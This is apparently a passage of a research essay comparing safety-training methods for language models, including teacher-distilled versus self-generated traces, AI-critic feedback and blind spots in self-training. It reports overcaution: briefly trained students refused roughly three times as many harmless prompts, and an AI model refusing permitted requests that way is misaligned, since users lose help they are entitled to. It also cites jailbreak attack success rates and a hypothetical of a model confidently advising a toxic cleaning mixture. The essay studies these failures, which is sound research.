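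OPSA's trial of different instructions offers further evidence. Each run used only 96 harmful prompts and 96 to 960 harmless ones. With the strictest instruction, Qwen3-0.6B's harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 83.2% to an average of 5.1%. Training on all 40,000 SafeChain prompts did hardly any better, at 4.4%. A model is unlikely to have learned what makes weapons, fraud and harassment dangerous from 96 prompts.

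Learning when to help seems to need more data. After the small runs, the student refused on average about three times as many harmless WildJailbreak prompts as it did after the full training, though the results varied widely. As with the ten-example models, training may have brought out a readiness to refuse more than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Elicitation reasonably describes what happens in training, but it is a poor definition of self-alignment because researchers would have to measure a student's knowledge before they could classify the method. The same STAR-1 examples would count as self-alignment if the student already understood the danger, and as ordinary teaching otherwise. Even DirectRefusal, which uses one stock sentence, could qualify as self-alignment.

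The term arguably still applies to teacher-distilled training. A STAR-1 student has no access to the policy or to DeepSeek-R1 when it answers a user. It has to identify the type of request, recall a rule and choose a response, as OpenAI intended for its own models. Two students that do this equally well behave alike in use, even if one was trained on its own traces and the other on a teacher's.

"Teacher-distilled" is a more informative name for STAR-1 than "self-aligned", because the student learns another model's judgement along with the habit of reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 picks a poorly fitting policy, as it did for the request about witnesses, the student learns that choice and has no copy of the policy to check it against. The argument from independent reasoning is also too broad, because any trained model answers without its teacher present, including one that learned entirely from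 human-written refusals.

"Deliberative alignment" is a less confusing name for both kinds of training because it describes what the model learns to do without implying where the training traces came from.

### When the improvement comes from a stronger critic

Even when a model writes all its own answers, its improvement can come from another model that judges them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) investigated this in chat models in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In a common pipeline of the time, a model first imitated answers by GPT-3.5, then trained with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by the stronger GPT-4. The second stage could raise a model's win rate on an instruction-following test by more than ten percentage points, which seemed to show the value of learning from feedback.

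The team then dropped the feedback stage and trained the models to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. These models did as well as those trained with the full pipeline, or better. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the pipeline's first stage, the feedback stage added little or nothing. So the original improvement had come mostly from replacing a weaker source of training data with a stronger one.

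GPT-4 also judged the final test, which may have favoured models that wrote like GPT-4. The team found the same pattern when Claude was the teacher, critic and judge, but that version has the same weakness.

Another of their experiments is relevant to who should write the training text. Llama 7B and Mistral 7B each trained on GPT-4's rankings of their own answers, then on its rankings of the other model's answers. The figures are win rates in percent.

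| Model in training | Llama 7B's answers | Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the source of the training answers moved the result by 2.6 points, little more than the statistical error, while changing the model being trained moved it by more than 23. The two sets of answers may have overlapped, because the team usually paired each model's answer with one from the teacher. Even so, the choice of model to train mattered far more than where its answers came from.

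Sharma and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 possible responses to explain why imitation can beat feedback. The teacher's responses centred on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher produced a better student than training on rankings of the student's own responses, even though the rankings were accurate. The student produced too few good responses for the feedback to reinforce.

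ThinkSafe's refusal instruction avoids this problem by changing what the student writes, so that safe responses are common before the guard filters them. The guard, which serves as the critic, rejects few responses and so has little effect on which ones are kept. Sharma and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to deliberative alignment, where a reward model given the safety policy both selects the traces and scores the answers during reinforcement learning.

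Later work suggests that a useful critic need not be very strong. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model judges answers against a principle as general as "best for humanity". It first answers the prompt, then criticises the other answers using its own as a reference, and picks the better one. Models trained on these preferences with reinforcement learning improved significantly on benchmarks.

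This weakens the idea that AI feedback only works when it comes from a model like GPT-4. But Meta had already aligned the Llama 2 chat model using human feedback, so the critic's standards came at least partly from people. A full answer to Sharma and colleagues would also have to show that the feedback works better than imitating a stronger model.

### Missing knowledge and blind spots

A student's self-generated traces can only draw on knowledge it already has. In ThinkSafe's KL analysis, the minimum change needed to make a student safe on a prompt grows as its own safe responses become rarer, from 1.6 nats when their probability is 0.2 to 6.9 nats when it is 0.001. An instruction can get even a student that lacks the relevant knowledge to write a refusal, but its trace would contain no real reasons for refusing. Training on such traces might train the student to refuse anything that resembles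 the training prompts.

Dromedary suggests that this is less of a problem for base models than Lee and colleagues fear. LLaMA-65b usually picked the more harmless answer even before alignment training, and training on its own principle-guided answers was enough to improve on that. Pretraining on a large part of the web evidently teaches a model something about harm. It is unclear whether this holds for a model a hundredth of the size, and LLaMA also had 16 principles and five examples. Even then, Sun and colleagues found that Dromedary sometimes made up information in violation of its principles.

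A student may also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Suppose a user asks how to clean a stained toilet, and the student recommends mixing bleach with an acidic cleaner, which releases poisonous chlorine gas. The prompt's label is "benign", so ThinkSafe adds no instruction. A guard that checks for malicious content may then pass the answer, which enters the training data as an example of good behaviour.

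Training on such an answer doesn't necessarily make the mistake more likely. If a student with weights θ trains on all its possible responses in proportion to their probabilities, the initial updates cancel out:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = 0$$

Because the student's response probabilities always sum to one, unfiltered self-training tends to preserve a blind spot on average. But in practice the trainer draws one response per prompt and trains on it for several passes, which pushes the student towards whatever it happened to write.

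A filter can make things worse. Say the student gives the mistaken advice 60% of the time and correct advice 40% of the time. The guard passes every mistaken answer but only 90% of the correct ones, because some of those mention poisonous gas. The mistaken share of the training data is then 0.60/0.96, or 62.5%. If the student learns this distribution exactly and the process repeats, the share reaches 67% after three rounds. (All these numbers are invented.)

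A student's confidence would be a bad way to choose its training data. Pathmanathan and Huang had their students answer each harmful prompt eight times, then kept the response each student was most certain of. Compared with taking a single response, this raised the attack success rate by 76% on WildJailbreak and 87% on StrongREJECT, as the students were often confident in their unsafe answers. These students had learned from outside teachers, so having a teacher does not automatically remove a student's blind spots.

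Some dependence on outside models is therefore useful if their mistakes differ from the student's. Existing pipelines don't guarantee this. For example, the model that filtered ThinkSafe's data (Llama Guard 3) and one of ThinkSafe's students (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) are both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B.
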